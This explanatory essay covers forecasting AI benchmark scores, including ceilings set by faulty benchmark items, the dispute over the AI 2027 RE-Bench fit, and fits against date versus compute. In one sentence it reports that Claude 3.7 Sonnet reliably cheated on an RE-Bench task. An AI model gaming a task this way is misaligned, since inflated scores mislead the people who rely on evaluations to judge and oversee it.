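Scott Alexander replied to the sigmoid argument in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off but denies that this makes levelling off likely now. His examples include United Nations projections that repeatedly expected falling birth rates to stabilise, and solar power forecasts that repeatedly expected installations to stop accelerating. He presents the Wharton sigmoid as the worst example and treats it as a prediction, though Ge and colleagues said it was not one. His examples can't show how often predictions of levelling off are wrong, and he also describes airspeed records, which did level off.

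Alexander thinks the best way to forecast a trend is to understand the process behind it. Someone without that understanding, he argues, should expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's Law. If the current era of AI began in 2019, it has lasted seven years and should last about seven more. He puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%.

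The arithmetic is correct if we assume we are seeing the trend at a random moment in its life. The trend will end within two years only if its total life is less than nine years, which means at least 7/9 of it is already over. The chance that a random moment falls in the last 2/9 is 1 - 7/9, or 22%.

This assumption makes seven more years the median, but Alexander also calls it the average. Alexander assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting at least s more years after the first seven is (7/(7 + s))^a. The 22% chance of an end within two years requires a = 1, which makes the average infinite because a small share of trends last extremely long. An average of seven more years requires a = 2, which raises the chance of an end within two years to 40% and lowers the median remaining life to 2.9 years.

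The estimate also depends on the starting date. Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and growth in METR's horizons seems to have sped up around the start of 2024. Counting from then, the trend was about 2.4 years old in May 2026, and the rule gives a 45% chance of another change within two years. That change could be a further acceleration, so neither 22% nor 45% is the probability of a slowdown.

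The forecaster also has to choose which quantity the rule applies to. Sandberg and colleagues justify a ceiling at twice the current level with the same distribution, but apply it to the level instead of the age. For METR's horizon, the level version gives a median of one more doubling, which takes about seven months at the original pace. The age version gives seven more years, or about 12 doublings, which would multiply the horizon by roughly 5,000. Both versions are supposed to assume nothing about how AI progress works, but a forecaster needs some knowledge of the process to choose between them.

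## Fixing the ceiling from knowledge of the benchmark

Early scores give little information about the ceiling, so a forecaster does better to find it another way. This is hard for an epidemic or a new product, because the final number of cases depends on how people behave and the size of a market depends on prices and competitors, all of which change over time.

The ceiling is easier to determine for a benchmark scored in percentages. It is at most 100%, and the main things that can lower it are faults in the benchmark, such as wrong answers in the key, questions that leave out necessary information, and tests that reject correct work. The questions don't change during the forecast, so experts can check them one by one. If 8% of the questions are impossible to get right, a perfect model scores 92%.

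### How the ceiling changes a forecast date

The forecast worked by hand earlier started from a score that rose from 40% to 60% in a year. For any ceiling L above 60%, the logistic curve through those two scores has the slope

k = ln(0.6 / (L - 0.6)) - ln(0.4 / (L - 0.4))

and the time it takes to go from 60% to a target score y is

T = [ln(y / (L - y)) - ln(0.6 / (L - 0.6))] / k

The table applies these formulas to five ceilings.

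| Ceiling | Score one year after 60% | Years from 60% to 80% | Years from 60% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77.1% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 76.2% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 92% | 75.5% | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 91% | 75.2% | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 89% | 74.7% | 1.6 | never |

Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 89% reduces the score predicted for the next year by only 2.4 points and delays the predicted date for reaching 80% by about four months. The date for reaching 90% is far more sensitive to the ceiling, because the formula divides by the gap between the ceiling and the target. Once that gap is small, each halving of it adds eight or nine months. The curve reaches 90% in 3.6 years if the ceiling is 92% but never reaches it if the ceiling is 89%, a difference of three faulty questions on a 100-question benchmark.

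Pimpale and colleagues fixed the ceiling at 100% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and then forecast when scores would reach 90%. If a tenth of the problems were impossible, the true ceiling would be 90%, the same as the score they were forecasting.

### Estimates for SWE-bench Verified

One forum commenter tried to estimate the share of impossible problems by fitting logistic and cumulative normal curves with free ceilings to four sets of scores. Every curve levelled off below 80%, which would mean that more than 20% of the problems were impossible. The commenter thought this was clearly too high, and suspected that a slowdown in progress had pulled the fitted ceilings down.

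Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated the benchmark's error rate by inspecting individual problems. They found 85 problems, 17% of the set, that none of the top five submissions on the leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these for unclear descriptions and overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If that rate holds for all the unsolved problems, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for problems that only one or two of the submissions had solved, the figure rises to 10%. They settled on an error rate of 5 to 10%, which implies a ceiling of 90 to 95%.

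The better figure for setting a ceiling is 6%. The other 4 points come from problems that at least one submission had solved, so a model can pass them despite their faults. Even 6% may be too high, because Brand and Denain judged problems strictly to get an upper bound. They counted one problem as invalid because its description mentioned only negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. The sample was also small. If its 40 problems were chosen at random, the 6% has a standard error of about one point.

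An easier method is to count the problems that at least one model has solved. The five submissions had together solved 415 problems, or 83%. Epoch AI, reviewing the results of a 2025 forecasting survey, found that the many models it had run had together solved 87%. The count can only grow as more models take the test, so 87% is roughly a lower bound on the ceiling. The bound is not strict, because a model that passes a badly specified problem once in twenty runs adds it to the count, although perhaps no model can pass it reliably.

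The number of problems in the test also varies. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its systems. OpenAI used 477 problems for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but all 500 for later models. If the 23 problems missing from GPT-5's test were all impossible, a perfect model would score 100% on OpenAI's version and 95.4% on the full set. The real difference is probably smaller, because in other runs models had already solved 11 of the 16 problems Epoch AI leaves out.

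A later audit, reported in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), suggested a much lower ceiling. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw was a test that required a particular implementation detail and so rejected many correct solutions. Other tests checked for functions that were not mentioned in the problem description. The flawed problems, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark, which implies a ceiling of about 84%.

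GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter with a specific name that the problem description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter and roughly when the software's developers had added it. A model that has seen the original fix in training can pass tests that would reject a correct solution written without that knowledge. Such contamination raises both models' scores and the highest score they can reach.

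Scores later exceeded most of these estimates. The record was 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, and Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% in June, according to van Weelie's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). If Anthropic ran all 500 problems, at most 25 are impossible for a model with Fable 5's training. That is close to the roughly 30 that Brand and Denain's 6% implies.

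To predict published scores, a forecaster needs the highest score a model can get by any means, including memorization. For SWE-bench Verified, that is at least 95%. The 84% figure is a rough estimate for a model that has never seen the solutions. It would be the right ceiling for a series of uncontaminated scores, but the published series includes contaminated ones.

OpenAI ran into the same difficulty with SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, which implies a ceiling of about 70%, yet the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. One reason is that some broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete fixes. The engineers who reviewed the tasks judged 34.1% of the benchmark broken, and for 9.4% of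 the benchmark they most often chose weak tests as the fault. Leaving those tasks out of the error rate gives a ceiling of about 75%, still 5 points below the top score, so models must have passed some of the other broken tasks too. An audit is more useful to a forecaster if it separates faults that make correct work fail from faults that let bad work pass, because only the first kind lowers the ceiling.

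### FrontierMath and a changing error rate

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished maths problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems. Because most of the problems are private, models are less likely to have memorised incorrect reference answers, so errors in the benchmark should lower the ceiling more directly than on SWE-bench Verified.

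FrontierMath's estimated error rate was originally 7 to 10%, according to Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. A month later, Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

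Epoch AI also has to allow for these errors when it combines benchmarks into its capability index. Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as 0 and, where it knows the error rate, the maximum possible score counts as 1. With a guessing floor c and a ceiling L, a score s becomes

(s - c) / (L - c)

For the first version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI uses error rates of 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4, so the ceilings are 57% and 60%. Guessing rarely works on these problems, so c is about zero, and a score of 40% on Tiers 1 to 3 is about 70% of the ceiling. A forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100% would place that model before the curve's midpoint, although the model is well past it.

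Suppose the best score on the first version rose from 20% to 40% in a year. The next table shows how the forecast changes with the error rate the forecaster assumes.

| Share of faulty problems | Ceiling | Months from 40% to 50% | Months from 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 5 | 10 |
| 8% | 92% | 5 | 10 |
| 33% | 67% | 7 | 17 |
| 43% | 57% | 9 | never |

Allowing for the original error rate would hardly have changed the forecast, but the revised rate rules out a score of 60%. The 57% ceiling may be somewhat too low, because the review in May counted only fatal errors. If the further problems that Epoch AI corrected had milder faults, the true ceiling was closer to 67%.

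The corrected version of a benchmark should have a ceiling near 100%, but its scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. A model could gain many points only because its correct answers now match the key, and a forecaster who fits one curve to both versions would count that gain as progress. When a model has scores on both versions, Epoch AI's index includes only the one from the newer version. Forecasters can do the same, or rescale the old scores before combining the two series.

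Experts can check a benchmark's ceiling, but their first estimate may be well off. It is safer to run the forecast with several ceilings, from just above the best score so far up to 100%, and use the audits to judge which are most likely. If the predicted date of reaching the target score varies greatly across the likely ceilings, a lower target will give a more dependable forecast.

### The dispute over RE-Bench

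RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research engineering, has no 100% mark. It consists of seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as speeding up a piece of code. METR rescales the results so that the starting code scores 0 and an expert reference solution scores 1, and then averages across tasks. A model can score above 1, so the ceiling depends on how much the experts' solutions can be improved. METR estimated a maximum for each task, but later forecasters used three different ceilings.

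Pimpale and colleagues averaged METR's estimates and set the ceiling at 1.67. Epoch AI got 1.82 by averaging the seven task maximums in the forecasting survey, which range from 1.25 to 2.53. It noted that some participants had forecast scores above 1.82, probably because they hadn't considered the limit.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used the highest ceiling. It accompanied the AI 2027 scenario and forecast when AI will outperform the best human coders. Lifland and Jurkovic also calculated an average of 1.67, and used it to choose a target of 1.5, which they called saturation and expected to be achievable. For the logistic curve, however, they drew the ceiling at random from a normal distribution centred on 2.0, with 0.25 as its standard deviation.

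The choice of tasks could account for differences of this size. Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of the seven tasks, one that models could solve by luck and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. Using Epoch AI's listed maximums, the average for five tasks could range from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are dropped. A forecaster should therefore calculate the ceiling from the same tasks as the scores.

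In June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 forecast. When titotal fitted a logistic curve with a free ceiling to the same RE-Bench scores, the curve implied that models were already near the maximum. titotal didn't believe this result, and offered it as evidence that the ceiling can't be estimated from the data until scores have clearly passed the midpoint. In titotal's view, the forecasters had guessed the ceiling with almost no evidence.

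The critique also challenged a sensitivity check. Lifland and Jurkovic had written that the ceiling didn't change the forecast much, since moving it by 0.25 shifted the saturation date by around half a year. titotal pointed out that they had tried only ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25, all above the target of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, models would never reach the target.

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose the best score doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 in a year.

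| Ceiling | Years from 0.6 to 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1.82 | 2.5 |
| 1.75 | 2.6 |
| 1.67 | 2.9 |
| 1.55 | 4.0 |
| 1.4 | never |

Across the range that Lifland and Jurkovic tested, the date moves by only about eight months. METR's average of 1.67 lies just outside that range, and the delay grows quickly at lower ceilings. Lowering the mean of the distribution from 2.0 to 1.67, with the same standard deviation, raises the chance that the ceiling is below 1.5 from about 2% to 25%. The forecast would then have had to include a 25% chance that models never reach the target.

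Lifland replied that it was reasonable to set the ceiling at the highest score the forecasters thought achievable. He accepted that this was a guess, but considered it better than doing no fit. He also saw no reason to give weight to a free fit that levelled off at 0.5 when reference solutions already scored 1.0. He was right about the free fit, and models had passed 1.0 by the end of 2025. But knowing that 1.0 is possible doesn't show that 1.5 is, so he didn't answer the objection about sensitivity.

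In a longer response later that year, the forecasters defended their ceiling as a judgment informed by METR's estimates and human experts' scores. They conceded that the sentence about sensitivity had been unclear, and in December 2025 they added "within this range" to it.

titotal found that the simulation code didn't use the fitted curve at all. Instead, the forecasters entered their own estimates of the saturation date, which Lifland said the curve had informed. The curve put saturation in 2026. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. The forecasters later said they basically agreed with titotal that the RE-Bench step had little point, and they attributed its inclusion largely to time pressure. They left it out of the model that replaced the forecast at the end of 2025.

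## Fitting against date, against compute, or through a general capability measure

With the ceiling fixed, a logistic curve has two constants left to estimate, the slope and the midpoint. Both depend on whether the forecaster fits the curve against release date, training compute, or a measure of general capability that has to be predicted first. With each choice, the forecaster assumes that something different will stay the same.

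### What a date axis assumes

Release date predicts benchmark scores because, over time, developers have used more compute for training, improved their algorithms and data, and learned to get more out of finished models. A fit against date combines the effects of all these changes in one slope, and extending the curve assumes that their combined pace will continue. The forecast can still hold if one of them slows down, as long as another speeds up enough to compensate.

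The combined pace has changed before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the general capability of record-setting models rose by 0.35 units a year until around April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) uses a rescaled version of the same measure. On that scale, the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A line fitted at the start of September 2024 and extended by a year came out slightly too low.

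According to Globaia's summary of a METR analysis, Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the speedup to AI systems helping researchers. A fit against date that used only the earlier years would miss this speedup, and so would a fit against compute.

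### What a compute axis leaves out

Developers choose how much compute to use for training, so a fit against compute can help answer questions that a fit against date can't, such as what happens if training runs stop growing. But the forecaster needs to know how much compute each model used. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compiles a record of 62 AI systems up to August 2026. It lacks training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. Only seven systems have both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

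Even known compute figures are not always comparable. Developers often train a small model on more data than would be most efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run, so its raw training compute overstates how good it should be. Pimpale and colleagues correct for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that should reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

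Their compute figures cover only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out the computation a model uses while answering and post-training, which includes the training that produces reasoning models. Both can raise a model's score without changing its position on the compute axis.

In principle, a forecaster can add the compute a model uses to answer as a second input. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) includes such a fit for two programming benchmarks, with each model making several attempts at a problem. The success rate rose predictably with the number of attempts, and extra attempts helped more for models trained with more compute. Outsiders rarely have this information for the record scores of closed models.

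Methods also improve, so a later model can reach the same score with less training compute. A curve fitted to 2023 models will therefore underestimate later models' scores, even if the compute figures are exact.

### From a slope per tenfold to a slope per year

Effective compute combines the two kinds of progress. It is the training compute C multiplied by an efficiency gain G, which is how many times more compute the old methods would have needed to match the new ones. Suppose the logit of the score p rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

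logit(p) = a + b log10(C × G)

Here b is the gain in logits from each tenfold increase in effective compute. If compute grows by a factor of gC each year and efficiency by a factor of gG, the logarithm rises by log10(gC) + log10(gG) each year. The slope against date is therefore

k = b × [log10(gC) + log10(gG)]

Suppose the score rises by 1 logit for every tenfold increase in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by efficiency. If compute quadruples each year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows by a factor of 12, or 1.08 powers of ten, so the score rises by 1.08 logits a year. Going from 50% to 90% is a rise of 2.20 logits, which takes about two years and about 157 times as much effective compute.

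A forecaster has to estimate b from models built with the same methods. Later models have both more compute and better methods, so fitting models from several years against raw compute attributes the whole improvement to compute. In the example, scores rise by 1.08 logits a year while raw compute rises by 0.60 powers of ten a year, so the fitted slope is 1.79 logits per tenfold increase in compute instead of 1. Multiplying 1.79 by the growth of effective compute counts the better methods twice and gives 1.93 logits a year.

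Multiplying the slope of 1.79 by the growth of raw compute gives the right answer, 1.08. But that slope holds only while compute and methods keep improving in the same proportion, so this fit relies on much the same assumption as a date fit.

### Current growth rates

The growth rate of training compute is fairly well known. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. That is 0.70 powers of ten a year, with an interval of 0.60 to 0.78.

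Efficiency growth is far less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. With b = 1 and compute growing 5 times a year, the best guess implies a slope of 1.70 logits a year. The ends of the interval imply slopes of 1.00 and 2.40, so the predicted time from 50% to 90% ranges from 0.9 to 2.2 years.

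Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates progress at a factor of about 1.6 a year with the amount of data and model size held fixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used two standard tests of text prediction and found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of a factor of 6 a year.

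MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. For each capability level, it tracks the models that set a new low for the compute used to reach or pass that level, then combines the levels using subjective weights. This measures how quickly other developers can match an existing capability with less compute. They may be able to learn from earlier, stronger models, so the figure could overstate progress at the frontier.

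The table converts each estimate to a slope against date, again assuming 1 logit per tenfold and compute growth of 5 times a year.

| Estimate | Efficiency growth per year | Logits per year | Years from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6 times | 0.90 | 2.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 1.15 | 1.9 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 1.48 | 1.5 |
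| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 1.70 | 1.3 |
| MIRI | 60 times | 2.46 | 0.9 |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) also reports that efficiency grows by a factor of about 3 per year, but it derives this figure from the falling cost of running models, so the figure doesn't apply to calculations about training compute.

### The total is easier to measure than its parts

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* splits the growth in capability into the same two parts, using the formula

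capability = w ln(C) + q

where C is training compute, w is the effect of compute, and q is the quality of the methods. To estimate w, it compares models of different sizes within one family, since these share the same methods. Only three families, all from Meta, had enough data. The next table shows what each one implies if compute grows 5 times a year. The gains are in units of general capability.

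| Family used to estimate w | w | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from methods | Total | Efficiency growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 5 times |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 4 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 20 times |

The total hardly changes, and it is close to the 0.55 units a year that the paper measured directly from the dates of record-setting models. The two figures agree because q is what remains after subtracting the effect of compute. A lower w moves part of the gain from one column to the other. A forecaster who expects both trends to continue can therefore ignore the split and fit against date.

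The split matters if compute growth changes. If training compute stopped growing, capability would grow about 55% more slowly according to the LLaMA 2 estimate, but only 33% more slowly according to the LLaMA 3.1 estimate.

A smaller slowdown is more likely. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and expects it to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and developers didn't compensate, for example by using more chips, annual compute growth would fall from a factor of 5 to about 3.6. With the average w of 0.168, the total gain would fall by about 10%.

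The formula also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the most direct evidence against this. In its experiments, described in the Epoch AI essay, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. At that rate, the efficiency gain grows about 2.6 times with each tenfold increase in compute.

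If this pattern holds, part of the measured progress in methods comes from running existing methods at a larger scale. A slowdown in compute would then slow efficiency gains too, and adding the two growth rates as if they were independent would understate the effect of the slowdown. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26.

According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scores higher on the capability scale, at 2.65 compared with 2.09. With w at 0.168, that difference corresponds to a 28-fold increase in compute.

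### Predicting general capability first

A two-step forecast predicts a general capability measure from date or compute, then converts that into a benchmark score with a logistic curve. The curve's slope against date is its slope against capability multiplied by the yearly growth in capability. If a benchmark's score rises by 2 logits per unit of capability and capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the score rises by 1.1 logits a year.

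The second step can use many more models than a direct frontier fit. Pimpale and colleagues fit it to all models, including those that never set a record, because they expect weaker models to follow the same relationship between capability and score. They need record-setting models only for the first step, where a straight line is usually enough.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced an early version of this approach, called observational scaling laws, in 2024. They took many public models' scores on several benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component, PC-1, explained about 80% of the variance, so it could serve as a measure of general capability.

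This let forecasters study scaling without training any models. But each model family converts compute into capability at its own rate, so a forecaster has to test some models in a new family before predicting the rest. Extending an old family's line would underestimate later families because it ignores improvements in methods.

Forecasters can also use Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena. Elo has no maximum, whereas PC-1 stops distinguishing models once they have saturated all its benchmarks. But an Elo rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool, so a forecast that a model will reach 1400 means that it would earn 1400 against today's competitors.

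*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead estimates capability and benchmark difficulty together, from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as their tests overlap enough, so the estimates can cover a longer history. But when nearly all models score close to zero, as they may on a new benchmark, the fit tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty, and a forecast based on it will predict progress later than it happens.

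A single capability number also doesn't capture specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A correct forecast of general capability can therefore give the wrong benchmark score if the next record-setting model comes from a developer with different strengths.

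### Six methods on the same 38 models

Pimpale and colleagues backtested six ways of forecasting frontier scores. Two predict the score directly from compute or date. The other four first predict Elo or PC-1 from compute or date, then use that to predict the score. The data covered 38 openly available models, released between March 2023 and September 2024, on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

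They divided the models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. They tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. They calculated errors only for the models on the frontier.

| Route to the benchmark score | RMSE from compute | RMSE from date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
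| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method predicted PC-1 from date and then benchmark scores from PC-1, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Date outperformed compute only in these two-step forecasts, although Pimpale and colleagues conclude that it did so overall. In the direct fits, compute was ahead by 0.6 points, which is too little to matter.

Much of date's apparent advantage comes from the poor result for compute through Elo. Elo measures which answers people prefer. Those preferences depend heavily on post-training, which the compute figures leave out. Post-training generally improves over time, so date can partly reflect it. That would explain why Elo worked well with date and badly with compute, although with so few data points, the gap could also be chance.

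A separate test on all the models compared how well each measure predicts a benchmark score when the model's value on that measure is known. PC-1 had an RMSE of 0.068, Elo 0.080, compute 0.102 and date 0.146. Date did worst because developers release small and large models at the same time. It is more useful for a frontier series, which leaves out most of the weaker models. A forecaster can't know a future model's PC-1 or Elo, so the errors for those two measures are not forecast errors.

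The backtest is too small to rank the six methods reliably. Each test group had nine or ten models, only some of them on the frontier, and some test periods lasted just two months. A model's scores on the six benchmarks are also not independent of each other. The lowest error, 0.082, is probably somewhat too low because it was picked from six noisy figures.

Some of the data also look wrong. The leaderboard gave Qwen2.5-72B a score of 1% on hard mathematics problems, although the older Qwen2-72B got 38%. A grading problem seems more likely than such a large loss of ability. A frontier series would exclude the 1%, but the second step of a two-step forecast includes it.

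Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best route, date and Elo, to forecast agent benchmarks because developers no longer disclosed the compute of most frontier models, and many of these models lacked the benchmark scores needed for PC-1.

### A compute boundary tested on later models

Zhang and colleagues had far more models. They fit a logistic curve in the logarithm of pretraining compute to the 98th percentile of scores on the same six benchmarks, so about 2% of models at each compute level should score above the curve.

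They divided the models into four periods. The first ran to the end of June 2024, and the other three were the quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted the boundary in one period and tested it in the next by counting the models that scored above it. The coverage error is the difference between the actual share of models at or below the boundary and the intended 98%. An error within 2 percentage points means that between 0% and 4% of the later models scored above the boundary.

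Four of the six benchmarks stayed within this range. The main exception was mathematics, where more of the later models exceeded the boundary than it allowed. Instruction following was a milder exception. Both exceptions were clearest in the earliest comparison.

Compute improved coverage less than the smooth curves might suggest. Averaged over all benchmarks and periods, the logistic boundary had an absolute coverage error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat boundary that ignored compute and 2.4 for a more flexible curve.

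Zhang and colleagues tested each boundary only at compute levels that appeared in both periods. Their main test therefore shows whether the relationship between compute and scores is stable over time, but not whether the curve correctly predicts models trained with more compute than any before.

The stability also comes partly from the short time between periods. If efficiency triples each year, it grows by about a third in three months. If a tenfold increase adds 1 logit, that growth moves a score near 50% by only 3 percentage points. Whether such a shift would be detectable depends on how closely the scores cluster around the boundary.

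A longer check used about 2,400 additional models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The earlier boundaries still lay above nearly all the best scores, except in mathematics. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and each tenfold gain raised the boundary by 1 logit, a boundary at 50% should have risen to 73% within a year, which would have been obvious. But in a breakdown of 1,346 of the new models, over three-quarters were variants of older base models, which can't show improvements in pretraining.

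Efficiency growth probably varies by benchmark too. On the mathematics benchmark, the boundary rose mainly for models with the most compute, which is consistent with the new methods working better at larger scale. Applying one rate of efficiency growth to all six benchmarks would underestimate progress on mathematics or overestimate it on most of the others.

Holding model size fixed instead of compute makes the changes look larger. For models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the estimated boundary rose from 3% to 94% on mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Some of this rise may come from training models of the same size on more data, which takes more compute, so size is a poor substitute when compute figures are missing.

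Among frontier models with known compute, scores on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with compute, but scores on two mathematics benchmarks did not. A curve fitted to the mathematics scores against compute would have almost no slope to extrapolate, even if those scores were rising quickly over time.

### Extrapolating to larger training runs

Developers can directly test extrapolation to more compute by training a series of models with the same methods. Bhagia and colleagues (2024) used a "model ladder", a set of small models, to predict the performance of a much larger one. They first predicted the larger model's task loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer less probability, and then converted that loss into accuracy. This works for multiple-choice questions, where the model can assign a probability to each option. It is less clear which loss to use for programming tasks and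 open-ended answers.

Krajewski and colleagues compared this kind of two-step forecast with direct fits. They fitted the curves to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and tested them on models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. Their simplest direct formula for the accuracy Q was

-ln(Q) = A / C^α

where A and α are constants estimated separately for each benchmark. This is a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100% and the logarithm of compute in place of time. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the accuracy so that guessing counted as zero.

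The direct formula missed by 1.5 percentage points on average, and a broken power law missed by 2.0. The two-step forecasts missed by 4.4 points when the second step was a straight line and by 4.7 when it was a logistic. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger misses to errors in the first step that the second step amplifies. The two-step curves also fitted the smaller models less closely on average, so amplified errors may not be the only reason.

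In the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, by contrast, going through PC-1 reduced the error, probably because PC-1 combines several noisy benchmarks and the second step draws on models outside the frontier. In a controlled series, the models already share the same methods and the direct relationship is smooth, so an extra step adds little information and introduces another source of error.

The controlled results also cover a limited range. If compute grows 5-fold a year, a 6.7-fold increase takes a little over a year. The largest known training run used about 80,000 times as much compute as the largest models in the fit. The curve also depended on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues switched to a dataset of ordinary web text, scores on mathematics and programming fell to chance level at the same compute.

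Scores on other benchmarks improve less predictably. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement with falling loss on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The 39% figure somewhat understates how many tasks a logistic curve could fit, because Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if a simple transformation made its trend a straight line, and they classed S-shaped jumps as irregular.

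Results on the same task could also differ between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another. The two studies differed in details such as model design and the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A compute plot can therefore have a flat stretch because the models are too similar, even if scores on the benchmark still improve with scale.

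Part of the problem may be that an average loss discards useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier accuracy scores. Across 66 tasks, it outperformed logistic curves based on the average loss by 44%. The method needs measurements taken during training, which outside forecasters don't have for closed models.

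## Forecast intervals and pooling across benchmarks

A fitted curve gives a single score for each future date but doesn't show how far off that score might be. A prediction interval gives a range of scores. If the method's assumptions hold, 90% of its 90% intervals will contain the score later observed.

### An interval for a straight-line logit fit

With a known ceiling, the forecaster can fit a straight line to the logits and use the standard formula for linear regression. The interval extends above and below the forecast by

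q × s × sqrt(1 + 1/n + D²/S)

logits. Here n is the number of scores, and s is the residual spread, a typical distance between the scores and the line. D is the time from the scores' average date to the forecast date, and S is the sum of the squared distances between each score's date and that average. The multiplier q depends on n and on how often the interval should contain the result.

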